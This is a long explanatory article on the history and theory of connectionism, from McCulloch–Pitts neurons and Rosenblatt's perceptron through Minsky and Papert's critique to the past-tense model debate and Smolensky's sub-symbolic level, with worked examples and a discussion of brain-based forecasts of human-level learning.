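# Connectionism, the modelling of neurons, and forecasts of human-level learning

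## What connectionism claims

Connectionism is the attempt to explain and build intelligence with networks of simple elements modelled loosely on nerve cells. For most of its history it was mainly a theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it as a movement in cognitive science whose members hope to explain intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks. Much larger networks of the same general kind now underlie the large language models behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting the next word in a text.

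People have drawn large conclusions from the likeness between connectionist networks and nerve cells. Some have concluded that a big enough network must eventually think, since the brain is itself a network. Others hold that machines will stay far from thinking until engineers copy neurons properly. Many have counted neurons to predict when machines will think. These conclusions rest on different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

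### From neurons to units

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branches, called dendrites, gather signals from other cells. When the combined electrical effect of these signals passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, down a fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike usually releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) that makes the receiving cell either more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes them. The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, though *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives an uncertainty range of 61 to 99 billion. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, receives about seven thousand axon terminals from other neurons, according to the review *Wilson–Cowan Equations for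 Neocortical Dynamics*. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives an estimate of 2,500 to 5,000 types of neuron in the adult mammalian nervous system.

A unit, or artificial neuron, keeps very little of this. It receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each x is the activation, or output value, of a sending unit, and each w is the weight on its connection, which corresponds to the strength of a synapse. Positive weights excite the receiving unit and negative weights inhibit it. Suppose three units with activations of 1, 0.5 and 1 feed a fourth through weights of 0.6, 0.8 and −0.7. The sum is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.3. If f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the fourth unit's output is 0.3. If f is an all-or-nothing switch with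 a threshold of 0.5, the output is 0.

A single number thus replaces a whole train of spikes, and modellers commonly read it as a firing rate. The model leaves out the exact timing of the spikes, the shape of the dendrites, and the ion channels (pores in the cell membrane that produce the electrical signal). Connectionists also do not usually model the different kinds of neuron or the effects of neurotransmitters and hormones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both omissions among the weaknesses of their models.

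Units are usually arranged in layers. Input units receive data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie between them. All units compute much the same function, so what a network can do depends mostly on its weights, and learning means changing those weights. In Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) used this rule to illustrate training when it awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to the neural network pioneers John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton. Most current systems instead use backpropagation, which computes how much each weight contributed to an error so that the training program can adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error.

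### Written rules and learned weights

In symbolic AI, the dominant approach for much of the twentieth century, programmers write down knowledge as explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. A program might hold the statements that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal, and a rule of inference for combining them. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) trace the contrast with connectionism to two ideas of what intelligence essentially is: step-by-step reasoning for the logic-inspired school, and learning representations from data for the brain-inspired one.

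To read aloud, a symbolic program needs someone to supply rules for turning letters into sounds and a list of exceptions. NETtalk, a connectionist network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg described in 1987, started with neither. They gave it English text paired with a phonetic transcription and let a learning procedure adjust the weights. In recordings from successive stages of training, its output goes from random noise to something like babbling, then to fairly good pronunciation, which carried over to text outside the training set. Whatever served as the rule about silent e in the trained network was spread across the weights rather than held in a single connection.

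These networks also tend to use distributed representations of concepts, in which many units together code one item and each unit helps code other items. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky called this kind of processing sub-symbolic, because its elements are finer than concepts. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton give the example of Tuesday and Thursday. If the two days have very similar patterns of activity, most of what the network has learned about one applies to the other without further instruction. A symbolic program gets the same benefit only if a programmer states that both are weekdays, but a rule about weekdays then holds exactly for every weekday, however rarely that day appeared in the examples. For decades, the main criticism of networks was that they could not match this exactness.

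### Sufficiency, fidelity and distance

*Sufficiency* is the claim that networks of simple units can do whatever intelligence requires. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of a 1986 book that helped to revive the field, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton hoped for "computationally sufficient" accounts of human cognition. The weak version of the claim, that some setting of the weights would produce a given behaviour, is easy to defend. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of idealised neurons can in principle compute any logical function, as Millière (2024) recounts in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*. The much stronger version, and the only one worth much argument, is that a network can learn the right setting from an amount of data and computation that somebody can actually provide.

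*Fidelity* is the claim, held in varying degrees, that the units and their learning must resemble real neurons. McClelland and his co-authors accepted a mild form. They argued that neurons are so slow that a brain working through one small step at a time could hardly recognise a single word as fast as people do, so a good model must process many things at once. They wrote that physiological plausibility added to the appeal of their models, but that their main reasons were psychological and computational. At the other extreme, some researchers consider a simulation without realistic dendrites and ion channels hardly a model of a brain at all.

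*Distance* is the claim that we can use facts about neurons and brains to estimate how many years remain before machines learn as people do. Optimists have relied on it when estimating the brain's computing power and predicting when computers will match it. Sceptics also rely on it when they argue that the wait will be long because so much about neurons is still unknown.

Present-day language models are evidence that networks of simple units are sufficient for intelligent abilities, but not that such networks are faithful models of the brain. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) observe in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic idea of units and weighted links has not changed, though researchers have changed the scale, the data, the training procedures and the arrangement of the units. The resulting networks do more than repeat their training data. About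 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Yet these systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, and their learning algorithms have no known biological implementation, as Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism*. If networks this unlike brains can write poetry and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems, those abilities do not depend on a close copy of the neuron.

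Hinton has come to hold this combination of views. In a lecture reported by Analytics India Magazine, he said he had stopped believing that "if you make them more like brains, they'll get better". He added that machines may become smarter than people before people understand the brain. If building such machines does not require understanding the brain first, the gaps in neuroscience are not evidence that human-level learning is far off.

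The word "simple" is harder to apply to the transformer, the network design that language models use. In a transformer, activity at one position in a text helps determine which other positions the network draws on. This requires multiplying activations by one another as well as adding up weighted inputs, and Griffiths and colleagues liken it to the memory addressing of symbolic computers. A critic of sufficiency can fairly say that engineers have borrowed part of the rival symbolic approach. Connectionists can reply that training also sets the weights that govern this routing, and that nobody writes the rules of grammar into them.

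The Blue Brain project in Lausanne, which set out to reverse-engineer a mammal's brain on a supercomputer, held that a model must be faithful to real neurons and that even a billion simple units do not add up to a brain. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, in which each neuron consisted of a cell body with simplified spikes. Henry Markram, Blue Brain's director, called it a hoax. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) records his complaint that such "point neurons" had no branches or detailed ion channels and left out 99.999% of the brain. Results could not easily settle the dispute. According to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010), neither group's simulation had senses or muscles, and the activity in both resembled sleep or epilepsy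 more than the behaviour of a cat.

In 2009 Markram said that building a human brain was possible within ten years, but his view that models should reproduce neurons in detail does not imply a date. The same Scientific American article describes the details of a biophysical model as nearly infinite in number and largely unknown, which is a good reason for somebody who shares Markram's view of neurons to refuse to name a year.

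*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) makes only the claim about distance. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared the human retina with computer programs that do similar work and scaled the result up to the volume of the whole brain. He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, where one MIPS is a million computer instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. The estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together. These programs need not be networks, so the estimate doesn't commit him to either of the other claims.

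Forecasts of when computers will reach human-level learning depend far more on some facts about the brain than on others. Goriely's range for the number of neurons spans a factor of about 1.6. At the pace Moravec reported, with computers doubling in capacity every 12 to 18 months, that range shifts the forecast date by about a year. A thousandfold disagreement over how much computation each neuron needs would shift it by ten to fifteen years.

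### Two neighbouring fields

Connectionism shares much of its mathematics with computational neuroscience and deep learning, but its aim is to explain how people think. *Connectionism coming of age* (Mayor, Gomez and colleagues, 2014) describes the goal as models of cognition that are compatible with the biological tissue that carries it out. The test of such a model is human behaviour. People detect a letter faster inside a word than on its own, so a program that read every word perfectly but didn't show this effect would fail as a connectionist model. The effect would be surprising if reading ran strictly from letters to words. The interactive activation model, which McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981, accounts for it by letting signals flow both ways, so that partly active word units send excitation back to the letters they contain.

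Computational neuroscience aims to explain brains. Doya (2023), in *Brain Computation*, a guidebook for students, introduces machine learning algorithms and then looks at how the brain might implement them. Models in this field are not always more detailed than connectionist ones. The Wilson–Cowan review calls the neuron a complex switching device but treats it as a binary switch, because a statistical treatment is the practical way to describe billions of cells. The model is still neuroscience because it has to match the activity of real tissue.

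Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, aims at performance. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) credits many of its major developments to the mathematics of efficient optimisation rather than to findings about the brain, and Millière concedes that understanding human cognition may not be its main focus. Popescu-Belis (2026) says in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* that language technology has not substantially deepened anyone's understanding of how human minds process language. However, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that language models fit human behaviour on a rule-learning task at least as well as the best earlier models, which built concepts out of explicit logical parts. A network built for engineering can evidently become a connectionist model once researchers test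 it against human behaviour.

### Chronology

McCulloch and Pitts published their mathematical neuron in 1943. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that could learn to classify patterns by adjusting its weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of such networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and most research on them lapsed until the 1980s. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed how backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers. In 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition to recognise a thousand classes of object in photographs, and computer-vision researchers quickly gave up their hand-engineered methods. In June 2026 Rothschild wrote that deep learning had finally fulfilled the promise of connectionism. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, published the same month,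 upholds in its title the 1988 objection that networks do not explain why anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs".

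## The artificial neuron and the perceptron, 1943 to 1969

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts devised the first all-or-nothing unit. In its usual modern form, the McCulloch–Pitts unit takes the same weighted sum as any other unit, but its inputs are all 0 or 1 and f is a switch with a threshold θ (theta):

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, otherwise 0

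If two inputs each have a weight of 1, a unit with threshold θ = 2 fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes AND. With θ = 1, one active input is enough, so it computes OR. If the second weight is changed to −1 and θ stays at 1, the unit fires only when the first input is on and the second is off.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) described the original, cruder model in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. It counted active synapses and gave them no individual weights. A cell fired when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses were active at nearly the same moment, unless any inhibitory synapse was also active. A cell could have several synapses on another, which was equivalent to a whole-number weight. Time advanced in steps of one synaptic delay, and the wiring never changed.

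They proved that networks can compute any logical function, except that a network without loops can compute only functions that are false when all their inputs are false, because a cell with no input never fires. They gave the example of an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if it is held there longer. In their network, the "hot" cell fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps.

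McCulloch and Pitts open by describing real neurons, which are more complicated than the ones they model. A real neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, its excitability swings above and below normal as it recovers, and frequent activity depresses it. They deliberately left these things out and proved that some of them make no difference to the logic. If inhibition merely raises a cell's threshold, or if a cell becomes harder to excite after firing, some network of the simple cells still gives the same results, though perhaps after a different delay. This is an early but narrow argument that models of neurons need not be biologically faithful. It covers only what a network can compute when a designer already knows the formula, which nobody did for tasks such as recognising a face.

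### Hebb's proposal

McCulloch and Pitts did suggest how a network might change with experience. An axon ending that could not at first excite a cell would become a working synapse if it happened to be active when the cell fired. Hebb built a theory of behaviour on a gradual version of this idea in his 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior*. He proposed that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, some growth or chemical change makes it more effective at doing so. Modellers now usually write the rule as

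change in w = η × (sender's activity) × (receiver's activity)

where η (eta) is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

Hebb added a way for experience to organise a network without a designer. Cells that are often active together form what he called a cell assembly, which can stay active after the stimulus has gone and so serve as the physical basis of an idea. He gave no mathematics. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, called Hebb's work a source of inspiration but objected that it had never yielded a model from which anyone could predict behaviour. Hebb's rule also contains no measure of error, so it strengthens connections whether they led to a right or a wrong answer.

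### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, thought the logicians' networks required implausibly exact wiring and that no refinement of them would ever account for biological intelligence. He assumed that a brain's most important networks are largely random at birth, so he described his own networks with probability theory instead of logic. He wanted them to be faithful to the brain's disorder and its tolerance of damage rather than to the details of its cells. Memory in a perceptron is spread over many connections, so he expected that removing some of its cells would slightly weaken everything it had learned rather than erase any particular memory.

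A perceptron has a "retina" of sensory units, a set of association units that each receive signals from a few scattered retinal points, and response units that give the answer. Learning changes only the weights of the connections from association units to response units. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the first machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. The machine filled a room, and electric motors turned the dials that stored its weights.

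In the 1958 paper, association units mostly gained strength simply by being active while the experimenter forced the correct response, which is close to Hebb's idea. The rule now known as the perceptron rule dates from 1960 and learns only from mistakes:

1. Start with any weights and any threshold.
2. Present an example and compute the output.
3. If the output is right, change nothing.
4. If the unit was silent and should have fired, add η to the weight of every active input and subtract η from the threshold.
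5. If the unit fired and should have been silent, subtract η from the weight of every active input and add η to the threshold.
6. Go on to the next example, and stop after a full pass without mistakes.

Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn OR. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, η is 1, and the examples come in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). The unit makes five mistakes:

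| Pass | Inputs | Weighted sum | θ | Output | Correct output | New w₁, w₂, θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The unit makes no mistakes on the fourth pass. It has learned weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, the same values a designer would have chosen for an OR unit.

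Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford independently published a related rule in the same year for a unit they called the adaline. Their rule compares the correct answer with the weighted sum before the threshold acts, so a large error produces a large correction.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Rosenblatt's perceptron convergence theorem states that if some setting of the adjustable weights classifies every example correctly, the learning rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of examples, provided each example keeps recurring.

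The usual modern proof is short. Treat the threshold as one more weight, on an input fixed at −1, and let η be 1 and the starting weights 0. Suppose that a correct set of weights w*, scaled to length 1, gets every example right by a margin of at least γ (gamma). Each correction raises the dot product of the current weights with w* by at least γ, so after k corrections it is at least kγ. Meanwhile the current weights lengthen only slowly. A correction happens only when they point the wrong way for an example, so it adds at most R² to their squared length, where R is the length of the longest input. After k corrections their length is therefore at most R√k. The dot product cannot exceed that length, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives

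k ≤ R²/γ²

For OR, R² is 3, and weights of 2 and 2 with a threshold of 1 give a margin of 1/3, so the rule can make at most 27 corrections. It made five in the run above.

The theorem applies only to tasks for which a correct setting exists, and it does not guarantee quick learning or correct answers on new examples. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, called it vacuous to cite the theorem as an assurance of learning, since a machine with a finite number of settings could find a correct one by trying them all. They found geometrical tasks for which the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. The margin γ in the proof can be so small that the guarantee has no practical value.

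### The promises of 1958

The Office of Naval Research, which paid for Rosenblatt's work, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington in July 1958. The Mark I did not yet exist, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected its machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain. According to the Times, Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He thought that recognising printed pages, handwriting and spoken commands was within reach, and that instant translation of speech needed only one more step, though a difficult one.

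In the experiment that the Times described, the simulated perceptron was shown 100 squares, each on the left or right of its field, and identified the correct side 97 times. This is weak evidence that it could recognise objects because, as Olazaran explains, it measured similarity by how far two images overlapped on its retina. It could not have separated triangles from squares of about the same size if both had appeared at random on either side.

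Rosenblatt was sometimes more careful in print. In the paper he had submitted that April, he wrote that a perceptron could learn to name an object's colour if it appeared on the left and its shape if it appeared on the right. But an instruction such as "name the object left of the square" was generally too hard, because it depends on a relation between objects. He concluded that this would need a system "more advanced in principle". But a year later he was writing that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas. He also complained that the popular press had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", citing a headline about a Frankenstein monster. The talk of consciousness came from the Navy's announcement as the Times reported it, but Rosenblatt himself made the prediction about translation.

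Rosenblatt gave no dates for these promises, whereas Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky did for some of their predictions about AI. Neural networks can now do everything on Rosenblatt's list, but he badly underestimated how far off this was. The one difficult step he expected took more than half a century and required many layers of adjustable weights.

### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

Exclusive or, or XOR, is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. If a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ computed it, four conditions would have to hold:

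- (0, 0) must leave it silent: 0 < θ
- (1, 0) must make it fire: w₁ ≥ θ
- (0, 1) must make it fire: w₂ ≥ θ
- (1, 1) must leave it silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No such weights exist, so the perceptron rule would keep making corrections forever. Geometrically, a unit divides its possible inputs with a straight line (a plane or its equivalent when there are more inputs), and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

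A network can compute exclusive-or with one hidden unit. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 1, fires only when both are on, and inhibits the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives each input directly with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5. When one input is on, the output unit's sum is 1, so it fires. When both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire.

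Researchers knew all this before 1969. Networks of McCulloch–Pitts cells could already compute XOR, and J. K. Hawkins used XOR in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of networks with one adjustable layer. But researchers lacked a good way to train the hidden unit. The perceptron rule requires the correct output of every unit it adjusts. The teacher supplies this for the output unit, but nobody can say in advance what a hidden unit should do, and when the final answer is wrong, the rule cannot determine which units caused the error. Rosenblatt listed the lack of an efficient way to train earlier layers among the main open problems in his 1962 book. Backpropagation later became the standard solution.

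### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had worked on neural networks himself before turning to symbolic AI at MIT, and Seymour Papert was a mathematician who had studied learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva. Their book covers much more than XOR. Minsky and Papert defined a perceptron as a machine that makes many small tests on a figure, multiplies each result by a weight, and compares the total with a threshold. They restricted how much of the figure each test could examine, because otherwise a single test could examine the whole figure and give the answer, and there would be nothing to prove.

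The "order" of a perceptron is the largest number of retinal points that any one of its tests uses. Some properties that look difficult have a low order. A figure is convex unless the straight line between two of its points has a gap, so tests on three points at a time are enough. Parity, whether the number of black points is odd or even, is the worst case, because at least one test has to cover the entire retina. For connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, the necessary order grows with the size of the retina. A retina of 100 by 100 points requires tests that each cover many hundreds of points.

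They also proved, with an argument like the one for XOR, that a perceptron cannot recognise connectedness if each of its tests covers only a small region. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first is in pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in pieces again. Let s be the total evidence for "connected", minus the threshold, in the first figure, and let a and b be the amounts that changing the left and right ends add. No test covers both ends, so changing both adds a + b. A correct perceptron needs s ≤ 0, s + a > 0 and s + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives s + a + b > −s ≥ 0, so the perceptron must wrongly classify the fourth figure as connected.

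Minsky and Papert were surprised to find that an ordinary serial computer can check connectedness with very little memory. H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can glance at a newspaper photograph and tell whether it has an odd or even number of dots, and the cover of Minsky and Papert's book showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. This reply defends the perceptron well as a model of quick visual recognition, but it is a much weaker defence of networks as a basis for general intelligence, because a patient person can count the dots or trace the pattern with a finger and a perceptron cannot.

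Minsky and Papert also objected more broadly to the idea of a general learner with random wiring. They argued that learning at a significant rate "presupposes some significant prior structure", so a perceptron should do well only if somebody has chosen its tests to suit the task. To the obvious counterexample, that people seem able to learn anything, they answered that people have highly structured brains, a structured culture to learn from, and many years to learn. This argument bears on the strong version of sufficiency, that a network can learn from realistic amounts of experience, and it does not depend on the perceptron having only one adjustable layer.

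Minsky and Papert proved much less about networks with several adjustable layers. In a short passage near the end of their book, they saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to "the many-layered version". They gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important problem and that someone might yet find a powerful convergence theorem. Their guess was already open to doubt, because Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had published a way of training networks with many layers in 1965, and Shun'ichi Amari had published another in 1967 that adjusted two layers of weights in a five-layer network.

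### The decline of the 1960s

Neural network research seems to have been declining before Minsky and Papert's book came out in 1969, although popular accounts blame the book for the loss of funding. In 1963 *Computers and Thought*, the main anthology of early AI, left out neural networks on the ground that their progress was "barely discernible". By the middle of the 1960s Widrow's group was moving into adaptive filters and antennas, and a neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to a robot project based on symbolic AI. Olazaran therefore treats the book as the "last push" in a decline that was already well advanced. But he adds that Minsky had been making many of the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, and the researchers he interviewed confirmed that these had done damage long before the book came out, so the arguments deserve more of the blame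 than the book.

According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research pointed out how much more the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, spent on symbolic AI than his own office spent on Rosenblatt. The machines were also hard to enlarge, because every weight in the Mark I needed its own motor. In a later paper, the sociologist Olazaran argued that the official reading of the debate, that the whole approach had to be abandoned, grew out of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. He holds on principle that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy. That view is more convincing for the word "sterile", which no theorem supported, but it goes too far for a theorem about parity.

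Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the connectionists' version of these events as the story of Snow White. Two sister sciences, one building minds from neurons and the other from programs, lived happily together until a rich lord called DARPA (ARPA's later name) appeared. The jealous programming sister sent Minsky and Papert as huntsmen to kill her rival. The heart they brought back was a pig's, meaning that their book had proved only that one simple class of networks was limited.

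Papert admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop money going to what he still considered misleading practical uses of networks. But he denied that he and Minsky had been trying to kill the field. He wrote that they had asked what perceptrons were good for, and that more than half of their book reported things perceptrons could do. He thought AI researchers took a study of particular tasks as a verdict on all networks because the culture of their field was to search for one universal mechanism.

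The book partly supports Papert. He and Minsky wrote in it that they were not against machines that learn, "exactly the contrary", and a mathematician reviewing it in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society (*Book Reviews*, 1972) praised it as a penetrating study of a field in which the most important discoveries were still being made. Yet in the introduction to *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert also dismiss most earlier writing on the subject as "without scientific value" and admit to a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception about holistic machines. Researchers who read this together with the remark about sterility had reason to take the book as an attack on their field, so Papert's account is more reliable on the content of the theorems than on why people read them as they did.

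Papert was still unimpressed by connectionism in 1988. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the connectionists' 1986 book, reported that a network with hidden units had learned XOR from examples after 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. Papert wrote that a believer could take this as proof that Snow White, his name for connectionism, was alive, and that a sceptic could answer, "But barely."

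## The sub-symbolic level and the dispute with symbolic theories

The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the group that wrote *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP, 1986), had a larger aim than getting a network to learn XOR. They wanted to explain how people can behave as if they followed rules when those rules aren't stated anywhere in their heads. Many linguists held that speakers store the rules of their language in a code that only the mind's language system can read. In their PDP chapter *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland answered with the example of a honeycomb, whose regular shape arises from balls of wax pressing on one another. A rule describes the shape, but the wax contains no statement of the rule.

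Their interactive activation model of reading gave some support to this idea. People perceive letters more accurately in a pronounceable non-word such as SLET than in a random string, which suggests that they know the spelling rules of English. The model showed the same advantage, although it had units only for letters and whole words. Both the model and human readers also showed the advantage for SLNT, which breaks the spelling rules, so in this case at least, the rules only approximately describe how people perceive letters.

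### How overlapping patterns share knowledge

Distributed representation is the main source of such rule-like behaviour. Suppose that six units represent animals and that three of them are active for each animal:

- robin: units 1, 2 and 3
- sparrow: units 1, 2 and 4
- penguin: units 1, 3 and 5
- trout: units 4, 5 and 6

A seventh unit should fire for animals that fly. Its weights start at 0 and change by the perceptron rule with η = 1, while its threshold stays at 1.5. The table gives the weighted sum for every animal after each of three lessons.

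| Lesson | Weights from units 1–6 | Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins fly | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Penguins do not | 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Robins fly | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

After the first lesson, the network gives the right answer for sparrows without having been trained on them, because sparrows share two units with robins. It also gives the wrong answer that penguins fly. Correcting this mistake makes its answer for robins wrong. After a third lesson, all four answers are right, and they remain right if unit 3 then fails.

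A local code, with one unit for each animal, would avoid this interference, but the network would no longer draw the conclusion about sparrows automatically. Six units can represent only six animals in a local code, but twenty in a code that uses a different set of three active units for each animal.

### The past-tense model

Rumelhart and McClelland chose the English past tense because psychologists often treated it as proof that children learn a rule. Children first use a few common verbs, mostly irregular, and get them right (*came*, *went*). Later they add *-ed* to invented verbs (*rick* becomes *ricked*) and also to verbs they used to get right (*comed*, and even *camed*). Eventually the correct irregular forms return. The change is gradual, and a child may use a right and a wrong form of the same verb in one conversation.

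The model received the sounds of a verb's stem and produced the sounds of its past tense. It had no hidden units. It learned by Rosenblatt's perceptron rule, except that its output units fired at random with a probability that depended on the weighted sum s and the threshold θ:

probability of firing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − θ)/T))

The "temperature" T sets the amount of randomness. If s exceeds θ by 45 and T is 15, the unit fires about 95% of the time.

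Coding the words was harder, because a fixed set of units had to represent words of different lengths and keep their sounds in order. One solution was to code each sound together with its neighbours, so that *cat* becomes the triples #ka, kat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word. But 35 speech sounds give 42,875 triples, and a network with an input unit and an output unit for each triple would need about two billion weights. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore used triples of coarser features, such as whether a sound is a vowel or a nasal consonant, and called them Wickelfeatures after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012), the model had 460 of these features for input and 460 for output, and so 211,600 weights. After 84,000 training steps, or 200 passes through 420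 verbs, it handled almost all of them correctly. It also went through a period of errors such as *broked*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Rumelhart and McClelland explained these errors with a miniature network of eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern contained one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to copy the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stayed the same. They first trained the network on one regular pattern and the exception, and after 20 exposures it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was applying the rule to the exception as well, and after 40 it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. After 500 it was nearly always right. Corrections for the regular patterns had outweighed those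 for the exception until the network stopped making errors on the regular patterns, and only then could it relearn the exception.

The linguist Alan Prince and the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the model in a long 1988 paper. They argued that its period of error arose because its training switched abruptly from a short list of mostly irregular verbs to a long list of mostly regular ones, and that children's vocabularies do not change so suddenly. They restated other objections in a comment printed with *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988). The code could not distinguish *albal* from *albalbal*, two words of the Australian language Oykangand, because both contain the same triples and a unit cannot register that a triple occurs twice. It also made *slit* and *silt* no more alike than *bird* and *clam*. The model could learn to reverse all the sounds of a word,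 which no language does to form a tense, as easily as it learned to add *-d*. When several answers competed, it sometimes blended them, giving *membled* as the past tense of *mail*.

These faults are serious, but most come from the Wickelfeatures and the single layer of weights. Smolensky replied that Prince and Pinker were condemning all networks because of one old model, and that networks with hidden units could now learn their own features. Later results largely support him. In 1991 Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained a network with hidden units on artificial verbs, and it made childlike errors without an abrupt change in the training list. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that most of the 1988 criticisms do not apply to a network that reads and writes words one sound at a time, and so needs no Wickelfeatures. But success with real verbs does not show that people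 use the same method. In 2019 Maria Corkery and her colleagues found that the 2018 network predicted people's responses to invented verbs less well than an older rule-based model.

The dispute also concerned how children learn. McClelland and Patterson argue that a rule should appear suddenly and apply to every verb regardless of sound or meaning, whereas a network should learn gradually and be sensitive to both. They report that the observations match the network on each point, though McClelland was defending his own programme and his opponents read the evidence differently. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and could not say who had won, but they found that researchers in many areas of language had adopted the model's emphasis on statistical structure.

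### Smolensky's level between symbols and neurons

Paul Smolensky, a physicist by training and a member of the PDP group, tried to say exactly what the new models were models of. He distinguished two kinds of mental processing. A beginner in physics who works through a taught procedure is using what Smolensky called the conscious rule interpreter, and he accepted that symbolic programs describe this well. Perception, fluent speech and an expert's hunches come from what he called the intuitive processor. Symbolic theorists had assumed that it too follows rules, only unconsciously. Smolensky proposed instead that:

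1. The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which changes according to a differential equation. The weights in the equation are its knowledge.
2. Each concept that a person consciously uses has a distributed representation in these units.
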